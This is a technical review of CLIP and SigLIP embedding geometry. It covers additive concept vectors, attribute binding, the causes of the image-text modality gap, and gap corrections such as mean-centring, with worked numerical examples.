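A caption can describe a blue apple, but a photo collection may not contain one, and a photo of a red car also shows a road and perhaps a driver. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) adapted ideal words to these conditions. They average the embeddings of several photos per combination, giving more weight to photos that match the caption well. They then compute each attribute's vector from the combinations that exist, which lets them build embeddings for combinations that no photo shows.

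They also keep the composed embeddings on CLIP's sphere. Their method finds a central point on the sphere, maps the embeddings to the plane that touches the sphere there, averages and adds them on that plane, and maps the result back. They found this classified combinations better than ordinary vector sums, and concluded that linear structure is enough for text but not for images. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) applies the same decomposition to flat and hyperbolic embedding spaces.

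On combinations without training photos, the image-derived vectors were more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shoe dataset UT Zappos (55.9% against 45.7%) but less accurate on MIT-States (36.1% against 45.3%). The image method learns from labelled photos, so its gain on UT Zappos may come from the labels as much as from additivity.

The supplement to *Not Only Text* also shows pictures that an image generator made from the composed embeddings. Multiplying the "burnt" vector by larger numbers produced pictures of increasingly burnt pizza. Adding "tiger" to "horse" gave something close to a zebra, and adding "forest" to "dog" gave something close to a bear. Like text-derived vectors, image-derived ones can encode whatever usually appears alongside a concept.

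### Does generalisation require additive embeddings?

A model that has seen many cats on people but no people on cats should still recognise both in the second kind of picture. Uselis and colleagues argue that reliable generalisation of this kind forces embeddings to be additive, with different concepts varying in perpendicular directions. Their proof covers concepts with two values each, a fixed encoder, and linear classifiers that gradient descent trains on some of the possible combinations. It has three premises:

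- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, some region of the space must receive exactly those labels.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations must classify all combinations correctly. One permitted kind of subset contains a starting combination and, for each concept, one variant that differs only in that concept.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted subsets must assign the same probabilities, as well as the same labels.

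Gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss converges towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Together with stability, this puts every training example exactly on the edge of the margin. A red car and a red shirt then get the same colour score, so the change from car to shirt is perpendicular to the colour classifier's weights. The weights themselves point along the change from blue to red. It follows that changing the colour adds a fixed vector, and that

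$$(p_{\text{blue}}-p_{\text{red}})\cdot(q_{\text{car}}-q_{\text{shirt}})=0 .$$

The converse holds in the same setting, so perpendicular additive embeddings are also sufficient for this kind of generalisation.

The result depends mostly on the stability assumption. If the four combinations formed a slightly distorted square, classifiers trained on any three corners could still label the fourth correctly, but their probabilities would differ. The researchers describe stability as an idealisation. CLIP's encoder is also trained once, on one dataset, whereas the proof compares classifiers retrained on many subsets. Real models may approach the structure the theorem describes, but the theorem does not imply that CLIP has it.

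The researchers fitted additive vectors to embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (vision models trained without captions) on three sets of images with controlled attributes. They first restricted the embeddings to the directions that linear probes use, then rescaled them so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the fit, as the car-shirt difference does in the example above. The sums explained roughly half of the variation in the resulting embeddings, with $R^2$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a randomly initialised network.

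The evidence for perpendicular directions is stronger. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. Models with a higher $R^2$ also recognised concepts better in new combinations. This fits the theory, but a correlation across models cannot show that additivity causes better generalisation. DINO has much the same structure as CLIP, so training on captions cannot be the only source of that structure.

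### Joining two inputs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, tested additivity without concept labels. They put one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. With $z_a$ and $z_b$ as the embeddings of the separate pictures, they then fitted the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ so that $w_a z_a+w_b z_b$ best matched the embedding of the combined image. For text, they appended one caption to another.

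| Inputs | First weight | Second weight | Cosine between fit and joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT-States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The joint embedding is thus roughly the average of the two separate ones, which supports describing a scene as a mixture of its contents. The fit is loose for images, however, since a cosine of 0.76 leaves a component perpendicular to the average that is 65% as long as the joint embedding. Some of the similarity would also appear with unrelated pictures, because CLIP's image embeddings tend to have positive cosines with one another.

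The test also provides little evidence about how concepts combine within a single object, such as "red" and "car" in a picture of a red car. The embedding of two inputs combined could be exactly the average of their separate embeddings even if "red" changed the embeddings of cars and shirts in completely different ways.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

A perfectly additive embedding cannot keep track of which attribute belongs to which object, which is known as binding. "A red car and a blue shirt" and "a blue car and a red shirt" contain the same two colours and the same two objects, so the sum of their concept vectors is identical.

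In the worked example, suppose that a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings. The red car and blue shirt add up to $(10,12)$, and the blue car and red shirt to $(10,8)$. The difference, $(0,4)$, is four times the interaction term. If that term were zero, the two scenes would have the same embedding. Exact additivity helps a model recognise concepts in new combinations, but it is not enough to bind each colour to its object.

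CLIP usually fails to bind attributes to objects when it compares images with captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP pictures of two objects, each with the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, and 50% to 51% of the time on two datasets of computer-generated animals.

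Both image and text embeddings still contain information about which colour belongs to which shape. On CLEVR, linear probes trained to identify a given shape's colour from eight options were right 96% of the time on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings. Probe accuracy somewhat overstates the amount of binding, because probes on image embeddings from an encoder trained to ignore binding still reached 66%. The image probes' accuracy also fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many.

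The image and text probes relied on quite different directions, with a cosine between their weights of 0.09 to 0.20 on the three datasets. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers and leaving CLIP unchanged. On the CLEVR test scenes for this experiment, accuracy rose from 58% to 95%, and the cosine between the probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75. Accuracy rose less on the swapped-word questions in SugarCrepe, a benchmark with real photographs, from 62% to 74%. The matrix also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary single-object classification.

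Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, located the binding information more precisely. With a separate vector for each position in a scene, sums of whole-object vectors explained 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings of two-object scenes, and sums of concept vectors explained 71%. After the researchers subtracted the concept vectors, probe accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for individual concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Most of the information needed for binding is therefore in the part of the embedding that a sum of concept vectors doesn't explain.

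The way CLIP's embeddings bind concepts into objects does not seem to follow a simple rule. Researchers trained small neural networks to predict the embeddings from lists of concepts, then tested them on objects missing from the training data. The predicted image embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but probes identified the right objects in them at most 20% of the time. If each encoder has in effect memorised its own vector for every combination, the image and text vectors are unlikely to match, which may explain why binding fails between images and text.

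Models that use one vector per input can avoid this failure. The same researchers trained CLIP-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes, using symbolic descriptions in place of pictures. With 125,000 possible objects, binding accuracy on unseen objects went from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in the training data rose from 30% to 40%. A sum of concept vectors and their products described these models' embeddings well. When applied to CLIP's embeddings, the same formula recovered individual concepts but almost no objects.

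## The modality gap: its shape and causes

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name and defined it as the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i .$$

For 5,000 captioned photographs from the standard COCO collection, CLIP's gap had a length of 0.82. The largest possible value is 2, because every embedding has length 1. The same separation appears in models trained on videos, medical images and protein sequences.

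### Differences beyond the mean offset

Image and text embeddings could differ only in their means, or they could share a mean and differ in most other ways. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that a mean offset of zero does not imply that matched pairs are close together.

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that most coordinates of CLIP embeddings have similar means in both modalities, while a few have very different ones. Two coordinates are enough to separate every image embedding from every text embedding. These coordinates also vary a lot in one modality and hardly at all in the other.

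Images and text may also differ in which classes lie close together. Schrodi's team averaged the embeddings of each class in several image collections, ranked each class's neighbours separately in images and text, and counted how often the two rankings disagreed about which of two classes was nearer. In nine of ten tests they disagreed about 50% of the time, as two unrelated rankings would. The exception was CLIP on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, at 34%. A mismatch this complete is surprising in models that classify the same images well, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

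Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, separated the offset between CLIP's image and text means from the remaining differences between the two modalities. Mean-centring reduced the distance between the means from 0.686 to 0.020, but the average cosine between a centred image embedding and its centred caption embedding was still only 0.315, or an angle of about 72 degrees.

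Finally, photographs and captions record different things. A photograph shows the lighting, the background and the position of every object, while its caption may mention only a dog.

Researchers also measure the gap in different ways, which explains some of their disagreements. Some train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. It can separate them perfectly even when the two means almost coincide, if the embeddings in each modality vary little along the direction between the means. Schrodi's team compared the distance between matched pairs with the typical distance within each modality, because the same offset matters less when the embeddings in each modality are more spread out.

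The size of the gap does not reliably indicate a model's quality. Across 98 models, Schrodi's team found that larger gaps correlated with slightly better performance, but the correlation reversed once they controlled for factors such as model size. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew and did not track the rise and fall in zero-shot accuracy.

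### How matched pairs can stay apart

A construction that Bangachev and colleagues use shows how a caption can be the best match for its image from a long way off. Give each image and its caption the same first two coordinates, and give them opposite values in the third:

| | Caption "a dog" (0.8, 0, −0.6) | Caption "a car" (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.28 | −0.36 |
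| Photo of the car (0, 0.8, 0.6) | −0.36 | 0.28 |

The entries are cosines. Each photo's cosine with its own caption is 0.64 higher than with any other caption, even though the image and caption means are 1.2 apart. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, each wrong match gets a probability of about $e^{-64}$. Removing the third coordinate and rescaling would make matched embeddings identical and raise the difference to 1, but the loss is already so close to zero that this would barely reduce it.

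Bangachev's team proved that separation can be unavoidable under SigLIP's sigmoid loss. Suppose all matched pairs have positive cosines and all mismatched pairs have negative ones. If each image had the same embedding as its caption, the image embeddings would have to be more than 90 degrees from one another. At most $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be that far apart, but SigLIP 2 has about a thousand dimensions and ten billion training pairs.

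The proof also gives a plane between the modalities. For any $d+1$ images, a caption that belongs to none of them has a negative cosine with each, so the opposite vector has a positive cosine with each. Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping convex sets, then gives a single vector $h$ that has a positive dot product with every image embedding. This $h$ can be chosen as a sum of positive multiples of at most $d$ image embeddings. Any caption that belongs to none of those images has a negative dot product with each of them, and therefore with $h$. All the images lie on one side of the plane perpendicular to $h$, and all but at most $d$ of the captions lie on the other.

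Real SigLIP models meet the condition only roughly, since some mismatched pairs have small positive cosines. Even so, a plane perfectly separated images from text in all eight SigLIP models tested on ImageNet. The theorem does not fix the distance between the clouds, which could be tiny.

### Narrow cones before training

Liang's team traced the gap to the random initial weights. They found that a neural network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, a small range of directions. In three trained networks, the average cosine similarity between embeddings of different inputs was between 0.47 and 0.56. In an untrained image network it was 0.99, and the cone persisted when the inputs were random noise.

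The network's nonlinear steps cause the high cosine similarity between embeddings. Stacks of purely linear layers showed little of this effect, while two layers with a sigmoid function brought the average cosine to 0.99. There is also a proof that a wide random layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually increases the cosine between two vectors unless they are already very similar. Many such layers in a row produce a narrow cone.

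The direction of the cone depends on the network's random initial weights. The same network, initialised 25 times and given the same data, produced 25 distinct cones. An untrained image encoder and an untrained text encoder therefore almost always start with a gap between their embeddings.

### Temperature and unavoidable errors

To see why training does not close the gap, Liang's team moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along $\Delta$, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. Fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap, while fine-tuning at low temperatures preserved it. Similar shifts slightly changed accuracy on five classification tasks, but accuracy improved with a larger gap on some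 tasks and a smaller gap on others.

A simulation with six image-caption pairs on a sphere suggested that mismatched pairs help keep the gap open. When two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own, closing the gap raised the loss at low temperature. Removing the mismatch eliminated this effect.

Mager and colleagues give a mathematical reason why errors and temperature interact in this way. At a very low temperature, the loss for an image is approximately

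$$\frac{\max_j x_i\cdot y_j-x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau},$$

which is zero if the right caption scores highest and grows with the size of the error otherwise. If the model cannot fix some errors, it can still reduce their cost by making all the cosines more alike.

Consider ten comparisons between a right and a wrong caption. The right caption leads by 0.1 in nine of them and trails by 0.1 in the other. Halving all these differences has the following effect:

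| Temperature | Average loss with differences of 0.1 | Average loss with differences of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.654 | 0.673 |

Halving the differences lowers the average loss at the low temperature, where the single error accounts for nearly all of it, but raises the average loss slightly at the high temperature.

Moving the clouds apart is one way to shrink the differences. In the dog-and-car example, raising the size of the third coordinate from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 0.6 for the others, and the lead falls from 0.64 to 0.36. But giving all four embeddings the same third coordinate of 0.8 would shrink the lead by just as much without creating a gap. Mager's argument explains why embeddings crowd into narrow regions at low temperature, but not why images and text crowd into different ones. That must depend on something else, such as where they start or the path that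 training takes.

The same arithmetic suggests another explanation for the result of Liang's shift experiment. Removing an offset and then rescaling stretches each cloud, which enlarges all differences, including those for mismatched pairs. This alone could raise the loss.

### Training without an initial gap

The initial cones are only part of the cause, because a gap also forms in a model that starts without one. Liang's team rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training on COCO, and the gap that formed was still 57% as large as the gap in an ordinary model.

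Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed more of the suspected causes of the gap. They used two image encoders instead of an image encoder and a text encoder, aligned their initial embeddings and trained them on 2,048 pairs of identical images. The data therefore had no difference between modalities and no mismatched pairs. After the loss reached zero, a linear classifier could still tell the two encoders' outputs apart perfectly on held-out embeddings. Fahim et al. concluded that the contrastive loss creates the gap and proposed calling it the contrastive gap.

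Mager's team ran a similar test on handwritten digits. Their two encoders started with the same weights, and each pair was two randomly altered versions of one image. The last row below uses a higher temperature.

| Experiment | Distance between means before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and captions, ordinary start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Photos and captions, aligned start | 0.04 | 0.75 |
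| Identical photos, aligned start | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Altered digits, same starting weights, temperature 0.01 | about 0 | 0.75 |
| Altered digits, same starting weights, temperature 0.09 | about 0 | 0.07 |

In Fahim's experiment, the loss made the two sets separable, but their means ended only 0.06 apart, far less than in CLIP. Mager's experiment produced a large offset without any difference in modality, but only at low temperature. One likely reason the offsets differ is that Mager's random rotations, crops and noise make some pairs of digits hard to match, so errors remain, whereas Fahim's model could match its identical photos perfectly.

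The number of dimensions also affects the gap. When Fahim's team trained a three-dimensional version of CLIP on 1,000 COCO pairs, the image and text clouds merged and then spread over the whole sphere.

Changing the loss provides further evidence that it contributes to the gap. Mager's team fine-tuned CLIP on COCO but replaced a small share of the mismatched image-caption pairs with image-image and caption-caption pairs, so the loss also pushed apart embeddings of the same modality. When they replaced 1% of the mismatched pairs, the distance between the mean image and caption embeddings was 0.12, compared with 0.88 under the usual loss, and the model matched images and captions almost as accurately.

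### What captions leave out

Schrodi's team argue that the main cause of the gap is an information imbalance, because an image contains more than its caption mentions. A photo of a brown dog on a beach might be captioned "a dog", "a brown dog" or "a day at the beach". The image encoder has no access to the caption, so no image embedding can be close to all of these captions and far from those of similar photos. This limits how well matched pairs can align, and training can then reduce the loss mostly by pushing mismatched pairs apart.

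The team tested this with computer-altered digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the images the same and named the digit in every caption, but varied how many of the other attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions listed more attributes and closed when they listed all of them, even though the untrained encoders had started far apart.

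They repeated the test with CLIP models trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, using either full captions or only half or a quarter of each. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. This supports the explanation on real data, although cutting a caption also makes it shorter and less grammatical.

In their last experiment, the researchers trained a model on full captions and then fine-tuned it on quarter captions, whose omissions make the right match less certain. The gap grew considerably more when they froze the temperature than when the model could adjust it. This fits the arithmetic above, since halving every difference between cosines has the same effect on the loss as doubling the temperature. Unlike changing the temperature, which affects all examples at once, moving embeddings can adjust the certainty of each example separately.

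### Where training ends

Two mathematical analyses reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether the contrastive loss closes the gap. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, derived the arrangement with the lowest loss for an unlimited number of pairs. If the encoders can produce any arrangement, matched embeddings coincide and spread evenly over the sphere. If each modality must stay in a cone of fixed width that extends in all dimensions, the centres of the two cones still coincide. A gap remains when images and text occupy different hyperplanes, which are flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The angle between the centres then equals the smallest possible angle between the hyperplanes.

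Yi's team therefore attributes the gap to dimension collapse, the tendency of embeddings to use only some of the available dimensions. CLIP's embeddings do show this collapse, but the theorem assumes that images and text lie in separate hyperplanes and does not explain why they do.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, studied how training proceeds and disputed that collapse is needed for a gap. In their simulations, the points began in two clouds with equal variance in every direction, and a gap remained after training. They also proved that if the clouds start tight and far apart, training first flattens each one along the direction between them.

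Once each cloud is flat, all images have the same coordinate $a$ in that direction and all captions have the same coordinate $b$. Let $S_i$ be the total probability that all the images assign to caption $i$. The push on that caption in the gap direction is then proportional to

$$(a-b)\,\frac{1-S_i}{2}.$$

A caption that receives more than its share of probability moves away from the images, and one that receives less moves towards them. When nearly all of each image's probability falls on its own caption, $S_i$ is about 1 for every caption and the push vanishes. Training continues to align the clouds in the other directions, but the offset stays. This produces the arrangement in the dog-and-car example, with a constant offset perpendicular to all variation within each modality. Chowers's team found that the gap in real models is only approximately perpendicular.

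Much of the conflict disappears because Yi's team describe the lowest possible loss, while Chowers's team describe where gradient descent stops in practice. The simulated clouds also end up flat along the gap, so a kind of collapse does occur, but as a consequence of training.

The other explanations are largely compatible too. Gaps formed without the initial cones, so the cones are not necessary, but they can make the final gap larger. Omitted details and low temperature are parts of one mechanism, because omissions cause errors that training cannot remove and low temperature penalizes those errors heavily. The experiments above contradict the claim that any one of these factors is the sole cause.

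### Two off-centre ellipsoids

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) describes the shape of the image and text embeddings before CLIP rescales them to length 1. In a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings, each modality forms a thin shell around its own mean, with almost no embeddings near the centre. Each shell is a tilted ellipsoid because the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Neither shell is centred on the origin. The mean's distance from the origin is 0.94 times the overall spread for images and 1.03 times for text. Because the shells are off-centre, rescaling their embeddings to length 1 produces a cone for each modality.

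Levi and Gilboa propose that the shell's off-centre position helps with ambiguous examples. They define an embedding's conformity as its average cosine with the other embeddings of its modality. On COCO, conformity is almost perfectly correlated with the cosine between the embedding and the mean. An off-centre shell has a central direction, which a shell centred on the origin lacks. A common street scene that many captions in a batch might fit can lie near this direction and have similar cosines with all those captions, while an unusual scene can lie further away and match its caption more sharply.

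An ordinary picture can have an unusual caption, so an image and its caption may need different levels of conformity. Levi and Gilboa suggest that separate shells make this possible. As evidence, they moved the image shell towards and away from the origin. Both the loss and the mismatch between the two modalities' conformity distributions were lowest near its original position.

This is modest support for the proposal, because a trained model should already be near a minimum of its own loss. The proposal also explains the off-centre shape better than the separation, since two overlapping shells could still give an image and its caption different positions. It is consistent with Schrodi's finding that the positions of CLIP embeddings can encode uncertainty.

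### What the explanations predict for concept directions

Suppose that an image embedding is $x=c_I+s+r$ and its caption embedding is $y=c_T+s$. Here $c_I$ and $c_T$ are constants for the two modalities, $s$ is the content they share, and $r$ is what the caption omits. When the person in the picture starts to smile, the embeddings change by

$$x'-x=(s'-s)+(r'-r),\qquad y'-y=s'-s .$$

If the gap were only the constant offset that Chowers et al. derive, the constants would cancel and the gap would not affect concept directions, however large it was. The text direction would also be perpendicular to the gap.

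The ellipsoid account predicts a small exception. If one raw embedding is 10% longer than another, rescaling both to length 1 shrinks the longer one's constant part more, so about 9% of the constant remains in their difference. This remainder differs between images and text because the image and text means point in different directions.

Missing information has a larger effect. If smiling changes the shared content by $(1,0)$ and also changes details that captions never mention by $(0,0.75)$, the cosine between the image change and the text change is 0.8. Mean-centring cannot raise this cosine, because it subtracts the same vector from both embeddings in each difference. Averaging over many portraits does not raise it either if the omitted details always accompany a smile.

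Liu's figure of 0.315 roughly indicates how much the modalities disagree. A centred embedding is one example's difference from the average, so the figure compares image differences with text differences for whole scenes. Agreement should be better for a single concept averaged over many images, because averaging cancels much of the omitted content. Schrodi's team also suggest that CLIP represents rarely captioned attributes on a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions. If so, text-derived directions should transfer better for properties that people usually mention in captions than for those they leave out.

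## Carrying directions and classifiers from text to images: corrections for the gap

A constant offset between images and text cancels when a user subtracts one prompt from another. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a whole classifier transfers from images to text as easily. They trained classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings and tested them on captions. If the classifiers transfer, an engineer can test a vision model on rare situations by describing them instead of finding photographs.

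### Why a linear classifier can ignore the gap

Their main result concerns a linear classifier, a matrix $W$ that turns an embedding $x$ into one score per class, $Wx$. It makes three assumptions about the embeddings:

- Every image embedding $x$ differs from its caption embedding $y$ by the same vector, $g=x-y$.
- All images have the same coordinate along $g$, so the gap is perpendicular to every difference between images.
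- Apart from that shared coordinate, the image embeddings average to zero.

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on large weights, with $\lambda>0$, and the target scores $e$ average to zero. Under these conditions, $Wx=Wy$ for every matched pair, so the classifier gives a caption the same scores as its image.

The proof splits each image embedding into $x=x_\perp+kg$, where $k$ is the same for all images and $x_\perp$ is perpendicular to $g$. Because $x_\perp$ and $e$ both average to zero, the expected squared error also splits:

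$$\mathbb E\lVert Wx-e\rVert^2=k^2\lVert Wg\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert Wx_\perp-e\rVert^2 .$$

The second term does not depend on $Wg$. A nonzero $Wg$ therefore increases the weight penalty without reducing the error, so the best classifier has $Wg=0$. Then $Wx-Wy=Wg=0$.

The result fails without the third assumption. Suppose smiling and unsmiling portraits have embeddings $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and their captions have $(3,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, where the second coordinate is the gap axis. The weights $(1,-2)$ classify the portraits correctly, with scores of 1 and −1, because the second coordinate is constant across the portraits and acts as an intercept. But the captions score 5 and 3, so the classifier labels both as smiling. If the first coordinate averaged zero, the classifier would need no intercept and would put no weight on the gap axis.

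Real embeddings satisfy the assumptions only roughly. For CLIP on COCO, the difference between a single image and its caption had an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean gap, an angle of about 46 degrees. For differences averaged over a class, the cosine was 0.94. Zhang's team also measured the cosine between the gap and each image's deviation from the mean image. The average was 0.00, which is nearly guaranteed because deviations from a mean cancel out. The standard deviation is more informative. It was 0.06, compared with about 0.04 for random directions in CLIP's 512 dimensions, so images vary slightly along the gap.

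### How well classifiers transferred

The main experiment tested the detection of 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs. The table gives a linear classifier's F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found.

| Trained on | Tested on | No correction | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Images | Captions | 56.4% | 65.5% |
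| Captions | Captions | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Captions | Images | 53.2% | 57.8% |

If the assumptions held exactly, the image-trained classifier would do as well on captions as on images. Mean-centring, which subtracts from each embedding the average of its own modality, recovered more than half of the performance lost on captions. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because captions do not mention every object in the picture. Zhang's team also report that the uncorrected classifier made the same decision for an image and its caption 96.4% of the time. That figure overstates the transfer, because a randomly initialised classifier reached 86.4%.

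Directions derived from text have to transfer to images, which was harder on ImageNet than transferring from images to text. Zhang's team combined 80 prompt templates with the 1,000 class names to make 80,000 prompts, and trained a linear classifier on 64,000 of them. The classifier was right on 99.7% of the remaining prompts but only 49.5% of images, or 50.5% with mean-centring. The team attribute the poor transfer to the lack of variety in the prompts. Many different boundaries can separate rewordings of one class name from rewordings of another, and most of them would classify photographs poorly.

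Captions were still useful for finding a classifier's faults. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, 95% of the training images of waterbirds have water in the background. Sentences about waterbirds on land predicted 32.6% accuracy on such pictures, close to the actual 32.3%. Further training on sentences about the failing cases raised that accuracy to 55.6%. But the estimates could be far off. For pink triangles in a set of computer-drawn shapes, the predicted accuracy was 50%, but the actual accuracy was 99%.

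Researchers now use the same correction with newer encoders. Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, trained a captioning model on SigLIP 2 text embeddings and then tested it on images. Matching the means raised its score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 79.3 to 102.2. Matching the spread of each coordinate as well raised it only to 103.4. They estimated the means from unrelated collections of images and captions, so the correction needs no matched pairs. *TextME* (2026) likewise trains on centred text embeddings and applies the result to centred embeddings of other modalities.

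### What remains after subtracting two prompts

Take the earlier model of an embedding as a modality constant plus content, $x=c_I+s$ for images and $y=c_T+s$ for text, and ignore what captions omit. The prompt difference $d=t^+-t^-$ no longer contains $c_T$, but the image still contains its own constant when a user computes its score:

$$x\cdot d=c_I\cdot d+s\cdot d .$$

The term $c_I\cdot d$ is the same for every image, so it cannot change their order. Text with the same content would score $c_T\cdot d+s\cdot d$, so images score higher than text by

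$$(c_I-c_T)\cdot d=\Delta\cdot d ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the modality gap. This offset vanishes only if the direction is perpendicular to the gap.

For example, suppose the first coordinate represents smiling and the second is the gap axis. The smiling prompt is $(0.6,-0.4)$ and the frowning prompt is $(-0.4,-0.6)$, so $d=(1,0.2)$. The average image is $(0.1,0.5)$ and the average prompt is $(0.1,-0.5)$, so the gap is $(0,1)$ and the offset is 0.2.

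| Portrait | Embedding | Score | Score after mean-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad smile | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Slight smile | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slight frown | (0, 0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Deep frown | (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A zero-shot classifier chooses "smiling" when the score is above zero, so it mislabels the slight frown as smiling. The scores already rank the images correctly, and subtracting the average image embedding fixes the error.

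### Four operations that people call gap removal

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, point out that researchers use "gap removal" for several different operations. Let $v$ be a unit vector along the axis that separates images from text, $\bar\beta_m$ the average coordinate of modality $m$ on that axis, and $\mu_m$ the modality's average embedding. The operations change an embedding $z$ as follows:

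| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtracting a fixed offset | $z-\bar\beta_m v$ |
| Projecting out the axis | $z-(z\cdot v)\,v$ |
| Projecting and rescaling | the projected vector divided by its length, $\sqrt{1-(z\cdot v)^2}$ |
| Full mean-centring | $z-\mu_m$, rescaled to length 1 |

Subtracting a fixed offset moves all images by the same amount and preserves their differences along the axis, whereas projection removes those differences. Full mean-centring preserves differences in every direction until the embeddings are rescaled, but it also removes any offset in directions other than the axis.

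For $v$, Sharma and Saxena used the leading principal component of the combined image and text embeddings. Across 23 combinations of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder with a dataset, this axis accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means. Even so, the four operations did not have similar effects.

The table shows the average changes in percentage points. Retrieval means finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption. Mixed search ranks images and captions together in one list and is measured by NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first ten results.

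| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy | Retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed search (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a fixed offset | −2.06 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Projecting out the axis | −2.13 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Projecting and rescaling | −9.14 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Full mean-centring | +2.47 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

### Why the effects on accuracy differ

If the gap were exactly constant and perpendicular, closing it would not change any classification. Chowers and colleagues proved that each image would keep its nearest caption, because moving all captions along the gap would change every squared distance between an image and a caption by the same amount. Zero-shot accuracy therefore changes because the real gap departs from this ideal, mainly in that class prompts have different coordinates along the gap axis.

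Let $\beta_x$ and $\beta_c$ be the coordinates of image $x$ and class prompt $t_c$ on the axis. The score is then

$$x\cdot t_c=x_\perp\cdot t_{c\perp}+\beta_x\beta_c .$$

For classification, Sharma and Saxena subtracted the fixed offset from the images only. This removes $\bar\beta_I\beta_c$ from each class's score, where $\bar\beta_I$ is the images' average coordinate and $\beta_c$ is the class's coordinate. The amount differs between classes, so the subtraction favors the same classes for every image. It changed 27% of predictions, turning 7.8% of all examples from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Projection instead removes $\beta_x\beta_c$, where $\beta_x$ is the image's own coordinate, and the result is almost the same because $\beta_x$ varies little between images.

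Mean-centring works differently. Before rescaling, the new score is

$$(x-\mu_I)\cdot(t_c-\mu_T)=x\cdot t_c-\mu_I\cdot t_c+\text{terms equal for all classes}.$$

The term $\mu_I\cdot t_c$ is the average score of class $c$ over all images. Mean-centring therefore removes any advantage that a class has on every image, whereas the single-axis operations remove only part of this average. Here are two classes with equal average scores:

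| Class | Average from the axis | Average from other directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Cat | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Deleting the axis leaves averages of 0.55 and 0.45, which gives "leopard" a lead of 0.10 on every image, a large one given that the scores of competing classes often differ by only a few hundredths. Mean-centring reduces both averages to zero. Training adjusts only the total score, so one part can make up for the other, and a trade-off of this kind would explain the opposite signs.

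Rescaling after projection makes the imbalance worse. If two prompts have coordinates of −0.6 and −0.8 on the axis, the parts that remain after projection have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6. If their projected scores for an image are 0.20 and 0.18, dividing by these lengths gives 0.25 and 0.30, so the second class overtakes the first. Prompts far out on the text side therefore gain both from losing a negative term and from the division.

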